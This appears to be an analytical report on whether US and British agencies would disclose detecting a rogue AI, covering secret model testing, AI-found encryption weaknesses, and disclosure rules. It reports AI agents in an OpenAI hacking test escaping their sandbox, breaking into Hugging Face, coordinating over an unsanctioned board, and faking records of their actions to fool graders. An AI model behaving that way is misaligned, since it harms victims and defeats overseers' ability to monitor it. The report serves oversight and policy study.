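By this reasoning, a rogue AI attacking American hospitals would probably lead to a public technical notice within hours or weeks, while one running quietly on a Middle Eastern ministry's computers might lead to no public notice at all. Even the notice about the hospitals might be a routine alert that didn't mention that the AI was rogue. Nothing suggests that any of the attacks in the FBI's December notice lacked a human operator. But if an AI had carried one out on its own, the bureau could have published the same addresses and advice, and still blamed "malicious cyber actors".

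## What US and British agencies have done with secret knowledge about AI

By 2026 the NSA knew a good deal about AI that the public didn't. It had learned most of what has since come out from AI companies, which told it what their unreleased models could do or let it test them, rather than from wiretaps or informants. How American and British officials handled this knowledge is the closest evidence so far of how they would respond to detecting a rogue AI.

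### The unpublished testing framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finished a framework for testing the most powerful AI models before their release. It wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework apparently comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House met its 1 August deadline, 60 days after that order.

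Under the voluntary scheme, the government asks companies to give it a model 30 days before they release it. The tests and the thresholds for models are classified. The framework is unclassified but the White House hasn't published it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. According to Semafor, people familiar with the plan told Politico that only American developers' top products would face vetting.

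The NSA does much of the testing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and found it unclear why officials kept it quiet.

AI safety advocates object to the secrecy. As Semafor put their case, governments don't approve medicines by secret methods or run secret safety tests on cars, and people have little reason to trust a test they know nothing about. Outside researchers can't point out a dangerous ability that the tests miss. A company with friends in the White House might also get an easier test without anyone noticing. Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that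 the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI while many of its details stay confidential.

Semafor's columnist defended the government. He argued that officials had little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He said the framework mainly gave the government a head start on what was coming, which could help it attack and defend computer networks, and that any government would want to keep that private. Supporters could add that a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to pass them.

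These are good reasons to hide the tests, but they don't explain why the White House hid the procedure. A list of deadlines and responsible officials would be of little use to a hacker. Officials left the framework unclassified, so they haven't formally claimed that publishing it would damage national security. A lawsuit is seeking its release. Such suits usually rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the government withhold properly classified information. To withhold an unclassified document, officials need another exemption, such as those for internal deliberations or companies' confidential business information.

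The claim that there was little to hide is also less convincing now. If the administration has turned down several models, it has made decisions that the public might want to question. If a model copied itself out of its test machine during the 30 days, the company and the NSA would know, but the public might see only a late release.

### Warner's account of Mythos

In June, two months before the framework was finished, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly claimed that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The NSA doesn't appear to have announced any such result itself.

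Several things cast doubt on the literal claim. Warner was repeating what he said the head of the NSA had told him, and the US official quoted earlier said only that Mythos had found flaws. "Broke into" also suggests an attack, whereas the NSA was using the model to test the government's own defences. And nobody has published how many systems it tried, so "almost all" could mean most of a handful.

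Officials have withheld the names of the systems, the nature of the flaws and how many remain unfixed, for the obvious reason that a list of unfixed flaws in classified networks would help an attacker. But this gives the public no way to choose between the two versions of the story. To correct Warner properly, the NSA would have had to release more than it wanted to.

It isn't clear whether the head of the NSA told Warner this in confidence. Members of Congress generally can't repeat classified information in public, though the Constitution protects what they say in debates. If an agency briefed the intelligence committees about a rogue AI, the public might first hear about it from a politician summarising a technical briefing from memory.

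### The encryption findings

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments were already planning to switch to "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different problems. In 2026, AI became another reason to switch quickly.

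According to VandeHei, in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google began privately telling the NSA and a federal centre for AI standards that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This information stayed secret for months.

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of classified government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some encryption in use today, according to the release quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement the same day that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". In OpenAI's *Joint statement on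 transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call for faster upgrades. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies encryption, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

The NSA didn't name the affected systems or describe the discoveries. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported these "promptly" to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders can't work out how long the government waited to warn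 the public after learning of a specific weakness.

Officials withheld the details of the discoveries but revealed that AI companies had made them. The NSA could have hidden the discoveries completely. An executive order in June had already required the government to speed up its move to post-quantum encryption, so officials could have brought the deadlines forward again and blamed quantum computers. Their disclosure is some evidence against the forecast that an agency would respond to a rogue AI with a routine alert that didn't mention the AI.

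The NSA may have had at least two reasons to publish. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, as Sabin noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026), so each day of delay exposes more messages. Private warnings also couldn't reach everyone who needed to act, because nearly every organisation uses encryption.

The secret was also getting harder to keep. On 30 November the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had paused possible breakthroughs in cryptography, and the NSA published its warning two days later. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one. VandeHei gives more weight to the NSA's alarm at the companies' progress and to intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the work. He says the warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

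### Guesses and alarm

Outsiders soon began to infer what the NSA had left out. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing but couldn't share all the details. He then advised people to assume the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, the two main methods of protecting websites today. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators in its guidance to find and remove several methods, including some that websites commonly use.

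Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the methods the guidance flagged that the discovery might be a way to attack a common type of elliptic curve without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use even when the attack is too slow to be practical. Soghoian (2026) collected these clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and cautioned that they might be inaccurate. Still, they illustrate a problem with tearlines, since officials can hardly tell people which methods to drop without hinting at which ones are weak.

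The vague warning also alarmed people. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. On 5 December the White House promoted the companies' statement alongside one from the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. An official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026): "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

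Officials who worry about panic can now cite an example, though not a clear one, because selling an asset whose security is in doubt can be sensible. Soghoian thinks people panicked because they lacked solid information. If so, a fuller statement might have calmed them. It might also have helped attackers, and outsiders can't weigh that benefit against the risk without knowing what the companies found.

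One way to judge a secret danger is to watch how the people who know about it act. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they took the findings seriously but didn't expect disaster within weeks.

### The reported request to stop looking

The government reportedly tried to limit new discoveries as well as news of existing ones. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, in a story carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of the sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but he wasn't sure that all the companies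 had complied.

The Reuters sources said the NSA was also considering longer-term rules. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta 2026) reported the same day that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An agency could truthfully deny slowing AI in general even if it had asked for a pause in one small part of it.

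Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the government's role, saying on a podcast that code-breaking was a special case and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". Critics think the restrictions will fail. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't, since nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it was classified.

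The NSA has kept a company's discovery secret before. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher found a powerful new way to attack ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack and told nobody else. The technique stayed secret for about 16 years, until academics rediscovered it and published it around 1990. IBM confirmed the story in 1994. The existence of the 2026 secret became known within months, and several laboratories with similar models could have made the same discoveries at any time.

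Critics of government hacking also suspect that the NSA may have already found these weaknesses itself. Soghoian raises this question, and says that only people with access to classified information could answer it. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so a weakness in common encryption is valuable to it, especially if few others know the details. Seeing new findings first would help it do both jobs. However, the agency publicly urged people to replace the weak encryption, which will make the messages of those who do harder for it to read. It can still exploit the weaknesses against people who upgrade slowly and in any old messages it has stored.

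The proposed clearances could affect whether laboratories disclose rogue AI if officials extended them beyond cryptography. Officials generally can't classify a company's own research, but people who accept clearances sign secrecy agreements covering the classified information they see. A laboratory that noticed a rogue AI in its own logs can publish that today, but it might need permission first if its staff had learned some of the information from the NSA.

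### Official guidance on AI control incidents

On 20 October 2026 the NSA, CISA, the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other agencies published guidance on "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent does something significant that affects the real world and that its user didn't intend. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses for AI.

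This definition covers far more than rogue AI. An agent that deletes a customer's database by mistake could qualify, even if the customer switches it off a minute later. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would qualify too. The definition fits a self-sustaining rogue AI less well, because it refers to the intent of a user, and such an AI may no longer have one. It also leaves out an agent that does what a criminal wants, as with most misuse of ARTEX. An agency would therefore have to work out whether anyone was in charge of an agent before it could confidently apply the label.

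The NSA says an agent might, for example, get around restrictions to reach systems or tools it isn't authorised to use, move sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't go, or find and exploit software flaws to gain access. The guidance sets out ten practices to help organisations prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from incidents that occur while they are testing a model.

The NSA says that organisations that follow the guidance should be better able to plan for incidents, recognise them, sort them by urgency, contain them "and then report" on them. It strongly encourages organisations to adopt the practices but doesn't require them to. In its announcement, the NSA doesn't promise that the agencies will publish the reports they receive or disclose incidents they discover themselves. A company could therefore follow the guidance and report every incident to the government without the public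 learning of it.

The NSA has now said publicly in the guidance that AI agents can break into systems without authorisation, during deployment as well as testing. That makes it harder for the agency to justify hiding the fact that such incidents are possible, though it could still argue that disclosing a particular one would expose a source.

### An intelligence chief in charge of AI

By early December Clayton was also chairing the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Task Force or "SI Force". VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly helped Clayton get the job, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. VandeHei also thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests and to handle a sudden encryption crisis.

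The appointment could speed up disclosure. If the NSA found a rogue AI, one official would receive the intelligence, have the power to declassify it, and already be talking to the companies that could shut the AI down. During the Ukraine crisis, White House staff who wanted to publish intelligence had to persuade a separate office to clear each release.

It also gives one person conflicting duties. Clayton must by law protect sources and methods. He also promotes the American AI industry as chairman of the task force, and in his statement on encryption he called cooperation with the companies "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". If an American company's model escaped, he would have to decide whether to embarrass a company whose cooperation he needed. A civilian regulator would be less involved in spying and might find it easier to publish, but it would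 be less likely to see the intelligence.

### The British record

On 16 October 2025 Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used his annual speech on threats to the country to discuss possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He said he wasn't predicting a Hollywood film and that AI might never mean people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could do. MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute were thinking about how to prepare.

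McCallum described no incident and released no intelligence. He could have given the same speech whether MI5 had secretly seen a worrying case or his staff had only read published research, so the speech is very weak evidence either way. Its main value may be political, because a prime minister who announced such a case would be confirming a danger that the head of MI5 had already mentioned, and might find it easier to persuade people.

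When the AI Security Institute's own agents acted against real organisations in July 2026, the institute published the number of incidents. Disclosing the encryption findings was harder, because the British had learned about them in confidence from the Americans. On 3 December, a day after the NSA's warning, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC (GCHQ's defensive arm), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned encryption currently in use. He said it was separate from an attack on post-quantum encryption that Anthropic had published that week, which independent cryptographers considered impractical.

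*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the affected methods or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. When reporters asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those questions were "for NSA".

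This is consistent with the rules on sharing intelligence. The British confirmed the discovery instead of replying that they could "neither confirm nor deny" it, but they did so only after the Americans had announced it, and they left the details to the Americans. If the NSA had stayed silent, the NCSC would probably have had to as well. The same would presumably apply if the NSA spotted a rogue AI and GCHQ didn't.

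The NCSC also used the American warning to urge organisations to act on its existing timetable. It kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems, even though Anthropic and OpenAI were aiming for 2027. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, so the NCSC may have felt less need to hurry. The companies may also have known more, or had more to fear from an attack.

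### When officials spoke and when they didn't

In these cases officials disclosed the most when they needed the public to act. Millions of organisations had to replace their encryption, and many companies had to prepare for agents that misbehave in tests. Officials published much less about the testing framework, the models they rejected and the flaws in classified systems, none of which required urgent action from outsiders. The public might have used that information mainly to criticise the government, which gives officials a reason to withhold it and critics a reason to want it.

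This fits the earlier cyber warnings, which agencies published when there were too many victims to contact one by one. The encryption case also suggests that an agency warning about a rogue AI could admit that something new had happened while withholding the evidence. People would then have to trust the agency's judgement that nobody was directing the AI. That is harder to accept than advice to replace old encryption, which organisations had good reason to replace anyway.

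Agencies usually keep quiet mainly to protect their sources, but that hardly mattered here because the companies had volunteered their findings and supported a public warning. If the NSA found evidence of a rogue AI by wiretapping a foreign laboratory, it would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet, so its behaviour in December may make it look more willing to disclose such evidence than it would be. But the encryption weaknesses posed no immediate threat, and officials might move faster if an AI were attacking hospitals.

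None of these cases involved a rogue AI at large. They are also only the cases that became public, and several of the details come from anonymous sources with their own interests in the dispute. At least three companies and two American government bodies knew about the work on encryption, yet it stayed secret for months. If an agency first detected a rogue AI through a single wiretap, far fewer people would be in a position to leak it.

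## Whether a sighting would stay secret, and what rules could change that

An agency can keep a sighting secret only until someone else publishes the same finding. The best evidence about who might do so is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face noticed first and told the public within days.

### Who found the Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking a hacking test inside sealed environments. On 8 July some of them reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems.

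Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the agents. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company said that it had told law enforcement and that an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack from end to end. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but didn't know which model the agents were using.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led its staff to odd activity on OpenAI's network. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

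Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a slightly different account from people who spoke to Reuters. They said OpenAI made the connection after reading the 16 July post, and the FBI already knew about the attack when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it. OpenAI complained of inaccuracies but did not specify them. In both accounts, the victim told the police and the public before the developer told anyone. An intelligence agency that had watched the attack would have had about three days before the attack became public.

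OpenAI could have raised the alarm much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents passing each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 6 July, OpenAI told a software maker about a flaw the agents had exploited in its product, and the next day it restarted the tests. The public heard nothing about the agents for another two weeks. A company can therefore behave much as critics expect an agency to, reporting the flaw without mentioning the AI, even if its staff just haven't understood what they are seeing.

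Neither company could have explained the break-in alone. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but it seems to have assumed that some attacker was running them. Only OpenAI could say that nobody had told the agents to do it. If the developer had been a laboratory in a hostile country and had kept quiet, the world would have known about the attack but gone on looking for a human culprit. An agency with an informant in the laboratory might have been the only outsider who knew that no human had ordered it.

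Even a willing developer may not show outsiders everything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and could redact anything that wasn't public, though METR said its report noted any important redactions. The investigation didn't cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of its judgement calls. Before publishing its findings in August, METR had urged companies to log such incidents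 routinely and open the worst to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

METR found that the agents researched ways to fake the records of their own actions because they thought a grader would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it small in scale. An agency that seized a rogue AI's logs would have to allow for the possibility that the AI had faked some of them.

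### What outsiders could find for themselves

Bollinger and colleagues, writing for Arcadia Impact in June 2026, shortly before the break-in, had asked whether people without secret access could detect a rogue AI at all. From their 14 interviews and a review of published research they drew up a list of 12 observable traces, and rated each for how easy it is to detect and how much it would prove. They recommended starting with three methods:

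- collecting conversations in which users report an AI deceiving or defying them
- using public internet records to spot an AI making unexpected connections or copying itself to new servers
- comparing what an AI tells its operators with what it actually does

None of these, they argued, needs help from intelligence agencies or AI laboratories.

Their ratings are less encouraging than that suggests, at least for a self-sustaining rogue AI. Only two of the 12 traces scored high on both counts: users' conversations, and output that doesn't fit the task, such as far more work than anyone asked for or a state's level of skill spent on something trivial. An escaped agent has no users to report it. The trace that best fits an escape is an AI copying itself across the internet. They rated the chance of detecting this as low from open sources, and as high only if regulators could see private data.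 The outside traces of an agent running its own model on its own hardware are "close to zero".

They also concede that outsiders can't see many of the most telling traces, and one interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share them voluntarily. Another pointed out that when an AI compromises an institution, the traces may be visible only to the victim. The Hugging Face case supports both interviewees. The company found the agents in its own security records, which no volunteer could have searched, and the public learned of the attack because the company chose to publish.

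As a remedy, the study proposes an international monitoring body, independent of governments and AI companies, with about $50 million for its first two or three years, mostly from philanthropists. The body would have no power to demand private records, but it could still affect whether an agency discloses a sighting, because an agency has less reason to keep a secret that a competent outsider may soon publish.

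### What only an agency would see

Whether a sighting stays secret depends on who else has the evidence, and on whether they understand it.

| What has happened | Who else has evidence | Why the public might not learn of a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks an American hospital | The hospital, its security firm, perhaps a cloud provider | They can't tell that nobody is directing it |
| A model escapes from an American laboratory | The laboratory | It may not have noticed, or may be embarrassed |
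| An agent runs its own model inside a foreign ministry | The ministry, if it looks | It may never look, and has little reason to publish |
| A foreign laboratory admits in private that it has lost a model | The laboratory and perhaps its government | Both may want silence |
| An agent gets into a secret American network | A few cleared staff | They can't lawfully talk |

In the last three cases, an agency could plausibly keep the secret for years. In the first, it could hide only its conclusion that the AI was rogue.

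A secret becomes much less likely to last as more organisations learn it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation holding the evidence has a 10% chance of revealing it in any month. The chance that the secret survives three months is 73% with one such organisation and about 21% with five. This assumes that they decide independently, which they may not. The companies and agencies that knew about the encryption weaknesses of 2026 kept them secret for months, probably because they were all consulting each other about what to say.

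### Members of Congress

If a sighting were serious, the agency would probably tell the intelligence committees. Members couldn't lawfully repeat the details, but they could say publicly that there was a secret.

On 14 February 2024, Representative Mike Turner, then the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, said that his committee had given every member of Congress access to information about a "serious national security threat", and he called on President Biden to declassify all of it. Within hours, reporters had learned from unnamed officials that the threat was a Russian plan to use a nuclear weapon against satellites. The next day, a White House spokesman confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but said that it hadn't deployed one and that nobody was in immediate danger. He added that the intelligence agencies had serious concerns about declassifying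 the material broadly.

Biden didn't release all of it. On 24 April Russia vetoed a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, then said publicly that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device. This plain official statement took ten weeks, although the gist had come out in a day. Andy Ogles, a fellow Republican of Turner's, wanted the House to investigate Turner for causing alarm.

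A similar announcement about a rogue AI would probably force the government to confirm something. It might not help a hospital, which needs addresses and file names rather than a warning that members of Congress are worried. It might also alert the AI before anyone was ready to act.

The House intelligence committee has a more formal power, under a House rule, to publish classified information by vote. If the president objects within five days, the full House can decide. In early 2018 Republicans on the committee used the rule to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump agreed to the release, although the FBI had publicly objected. The case shows that the procedure works when the president agrees with the committee. Overruling a president who wants to hide a sighting would be harder, because it would need a House majority willing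 to take responsibility for any intelligence source lost as a result.

Congress has been quick to ask about AI incidents once they are public. On 31 July 2026 Ogles and a Democratic colleague asked OpenAI to brief them on the Hugging Face attack, in a letter posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cyber agencies access to information about its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). All three acted after the companies' own announcements, and most members of Congress would not know to ask about a sighting that was kept secret.

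### Whistleblowers, leaks and lawsuits

An analyst who thought an agency was wrongly hiding a rogue AI could complain to its inspector general, an internal watchdog. Under a 1998 law, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint about an "urgent concern" is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an agency's lawyers could argue that a dispute over withholding a sighting falls under that exclusion. The law expressly covers deliberately misleading Congress, so the analyst would have a stronger case if the agency had also done that.

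This procedure sends complaints to congressional committees rather than to the public, and in 2019 it nearly failed to do that. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine both urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't qualify. The complaint became public only because the inspector general told the committees it existed and they protested publicly. Trump fired the inspector general the following April.

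Leaks are faster but risky for the leaker. In May 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent reporters a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election officials and a voting software supplier. The Intercept published it on 5 June, a month after the date on the report. The NSA found that only six people had printed it, which led investigators to Winner within days, and a court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison. Some state election officials said they first learned of the hacking attempts from the leak. A leaked report on a rogue AI could be just as useful to the AI's victims, but an analyst who knew Winner's story might well decide not to leak it. Officials with more power risk less by leaking. In the case of the 1979 flash over the South Atlantic, a leak ended the secrecy after 33 days.

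Lawsuits, like the one over the White House's testing framework, are slower, and judges rarely second-guess agencies about which records would damage national security if released. The requester also has to know roughly what to ask for. A lawsuit might produce a useful history of a sighting years later, but it almost certainly wouldn't reveal the sighting in time to serve as a warning.

### Release ordered by law

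Congress can also pass a law ordering agencies to declassify information. The COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023 passed the House by 419 votes to none and the Senate without objection, and President Biden signed it on 20 March. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to declassify "any and all information" on possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the origin of COVID-19, including the names, symptoms and jobs of institute researchers who fell ill in autumn 2019. The Director could redact only what was necessary to protect sources and methods.

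The Director's office published its report on 23 June, five days late. It was about ten pages long. It confirmed that several researchers had been ill that autumn, with symptoms that were consistent with COVID-19 but could have had other causes. It did not name them. It also said that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, the FBI and the Energy Department leaned towards a laboratory accident, and the CIA and one other agency couldn't decide. Critics in Congress complained that they had ordered the release of the intelligence but received a summary.

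The summary was still useful because it explained, more fully than any agency had before, that the agencies were split and why the researchers' illnesses did little to settle the pandemic's origin. But it came more than three years after the pandemic began, and the exemption for sources and methods let the Director decide how much of the "any and all" information to release. When Biden signed the law, he also reserved his constitutional power to withhold information whose release would harm national security. A law written after a rogue AI came to light would probably be too late to stop it, and would have the same loophole.

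Congress could instead pass a standing disclosure law before agencies have anything to hide. The closest proposal so far is one that Senators Chuck Schumer and Mike Rounds made in 2023 about unidentified flying objects. It would have required agencies to give all their records on the subject to an independent board, which would have presumed that each record should be disclosed immediately. The senators copied the idea from the 1992 law on President Kennedy's assassination. The Senate passed their proposal as part of a defence bill, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the board that December. The Kennedy law worked fairly well but slowly. Its board got many records released in the 1990s, but successive presidents postponed the release of others past the 25-year deadline.

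Unlike the other routes, a board of that kind would take the decision away from the agency that owns the source. It would suit old sightings better than live ones, because it reviews records after they have been filed.

### A deadline and a default to publish

For a live sighting, governments could adapt the Vulnerabilities Equities Process that the United States uses for software flaws. Nobody appears to have proposed this for rogue AI, so the following version is an extrapolation:

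1. An agency registers a possible sighting with a board within 24 hours. The board includes departments that speak for likely victims, such as hospitals and banks.
2. Within three days the agency privately warns whoever can stop the AI, unless the board agrees to wait.
3. Within 60 days it publishes what it has found, with its sources removed, unless a cabinet-level official signs a waiver and gives reasons.
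4. A waiver lasts 60 days, and the intelligence committees get a copy.

The main effect would be that keeping a sighting secret requires action. At present, it stays secret if officials do nothing, and an official who wants to publish has to persuade everyone else. Under this rule, a senior official would have to sign for each further period of secrecy, knowing that investigators might later see the signature.

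The invented figures used earlier illustrate how much that could achieve. An agency that hoped to go on watching a rogue AI valued a private warning at $60 million and expected it to cost $75 million, $15 million too much for it to give one. If staying silent brought the agency $20 million worth of paperwork and awkward questions, it would give the warning. For full publication, the agency would expect a benefit of $30 million and a cost of $180 million ($150 million for the damage to its tap and $30 million for the intelligence it would stop collecting). A modest penalty wouldn't close that gap. That is a reason to set a short deadline for the private warning and a longer one for publication, by which time the tap may matter less.

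An agency could most easily avoid the rule by never calling anything a sighting. It could file the activity as a suspected criminal intrusion, and it might honestly believe this, because it is hard to show that no human is in charge. The board could require agencies to register any AI-driven intrusion for which they had found no human operator after, say, 30 days. The register would then include many ordinary crimes, and the board would need staff to sort through them.

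Agencies would also ask for an exemption for intelligence from allies, as they have for software flaws. If they got it, neither the American board nor any British one would review sightings from the other country's agencies, such as GCHQ or the NSA. Waivers could also become routine. An official who has signed four has a reason to sign a fifth, since publishing would prompt questions about the first four.

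### Summaries written at the outset

Whenever analysts write a secret report on a possible rogue AI, officials could also have them write a public version the same day, so that it is ready if anyone decides to publish it. American intelligence directives already encourage analysts to produce tearlines, which are less sensitive versions of their reports, so that allies and local police can use their findings. Writing a version for the public would extend that practice.

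Preparing a version that is safe to release in advance changes incentives less than a deadline does, but it removes an excuse for delay. In a crisis, the people who know the source best are busy, and they can truthfully say that a safe version will take weeks. If the text already exists, the president can release it in an afternoon. The prepared text would also record what the agency could safely have said and when, which an inspector general could compare with what the agency did say.

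Intelligence agencies can publish useful warnings without citing secrets. In June 2026 the American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned that frontier AI would transform hacking, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop noted that they didn't cite any classified source and that much of their reasoning matched what outside experts had been saying. That made the forecast easy to release. A sighting would be harder to disclose, because the agency would be claiming that something particular had happened, and people would want to know how it knew.

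Hugging Face's disclosure is a better example. Three days after the attack ended, the company described how the intruder got in, said which parts of its investigation were unfinished, and said it didn't know which model was responsible. An agency could likewise disclose what it had found and what it was still unsure about.

An agency could defeat the purpose of a disclosure rule by writing a bland report. Analysts who expected a release might leave their suspicion of autonomy out of the public version, or out of the secret report as well. A fixed form would help a little if it required one sentence on whether the analysts think a person is directing the AI and another on how confident they are. They could still write "unknown" every time, but investigators might later check that written answer against the evidence.

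### Warning levels as triggers

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, proposed their warning levels so that officials and engineers could agree on responses before a crisis, not as a rule for declassification. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended "red-lines" or "triggers" that would activate government emergency plans. A government could combine the two ideas by promising in advance to tell the intelligence committees at level 2, the affected companies at level 3 and the public at level 4.

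The promise is attractive because officials would make it before they knew whose AI it was. A president who later wanted to spare an American company or avoid a quarrel with China would have to break a public commitment.

But the levels are too loose to bind anyone. Level 4 covers, among other things, a single case that combines three of the framework's seven indicators with evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face agents could be rated level 1, because they were in a controlled test, or level 4, because they stole credentials, faked some of their records and hacked a real company. An agency that wanted to stay silent could defend choosing level 1.

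The levels also track how widespread and harmful the behaviour is, so a single rogue AI doing no visible harm on a foreign ministry's computers might count as an "isolated" incident at level 2. Disclosure triggers would be better if they depended on a few facts about the case. For example, an agency might have to publish if the AI has survived an attempt to shut it down or has reached a third country.

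Governments publish threat levels without the intelligence behind them. Britain has announced its terrorism threat level since 2006, and officials rather than ministers set it. The American colour-coded system, which ran from 2002 to 2011, was at yellow or orange most of the time and came with little guidance on what people should do. Tom Ridge, the first Homeland Security secretary, later wrote that colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 election and that he had wondered whether politics was the reason. A public AI warning system would need someone independent to set the level, and some instructions for hospitals and companies at each level.

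### A council of companies and agencies

The most developed recent proposal is for more sharing inside the government. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, calls for an AI risks council where technical leaders from the main American laboratories would meet weekly with senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and intelligence about foreign models, and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment for one White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes a similar case for shared data and joint analysis of threats from AI.

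The council would address the problem exposed by the Hugging Face case, where the victim and the developer each knew only half of what had happened. If the NSA saw an unexplained agent abroad, a laboratory's engineers might recognise their own model's behaviour. The weekly meeting would also make a sighting harder to hide, because several agencies and companies would know about it and one named official would be responsible for acting.

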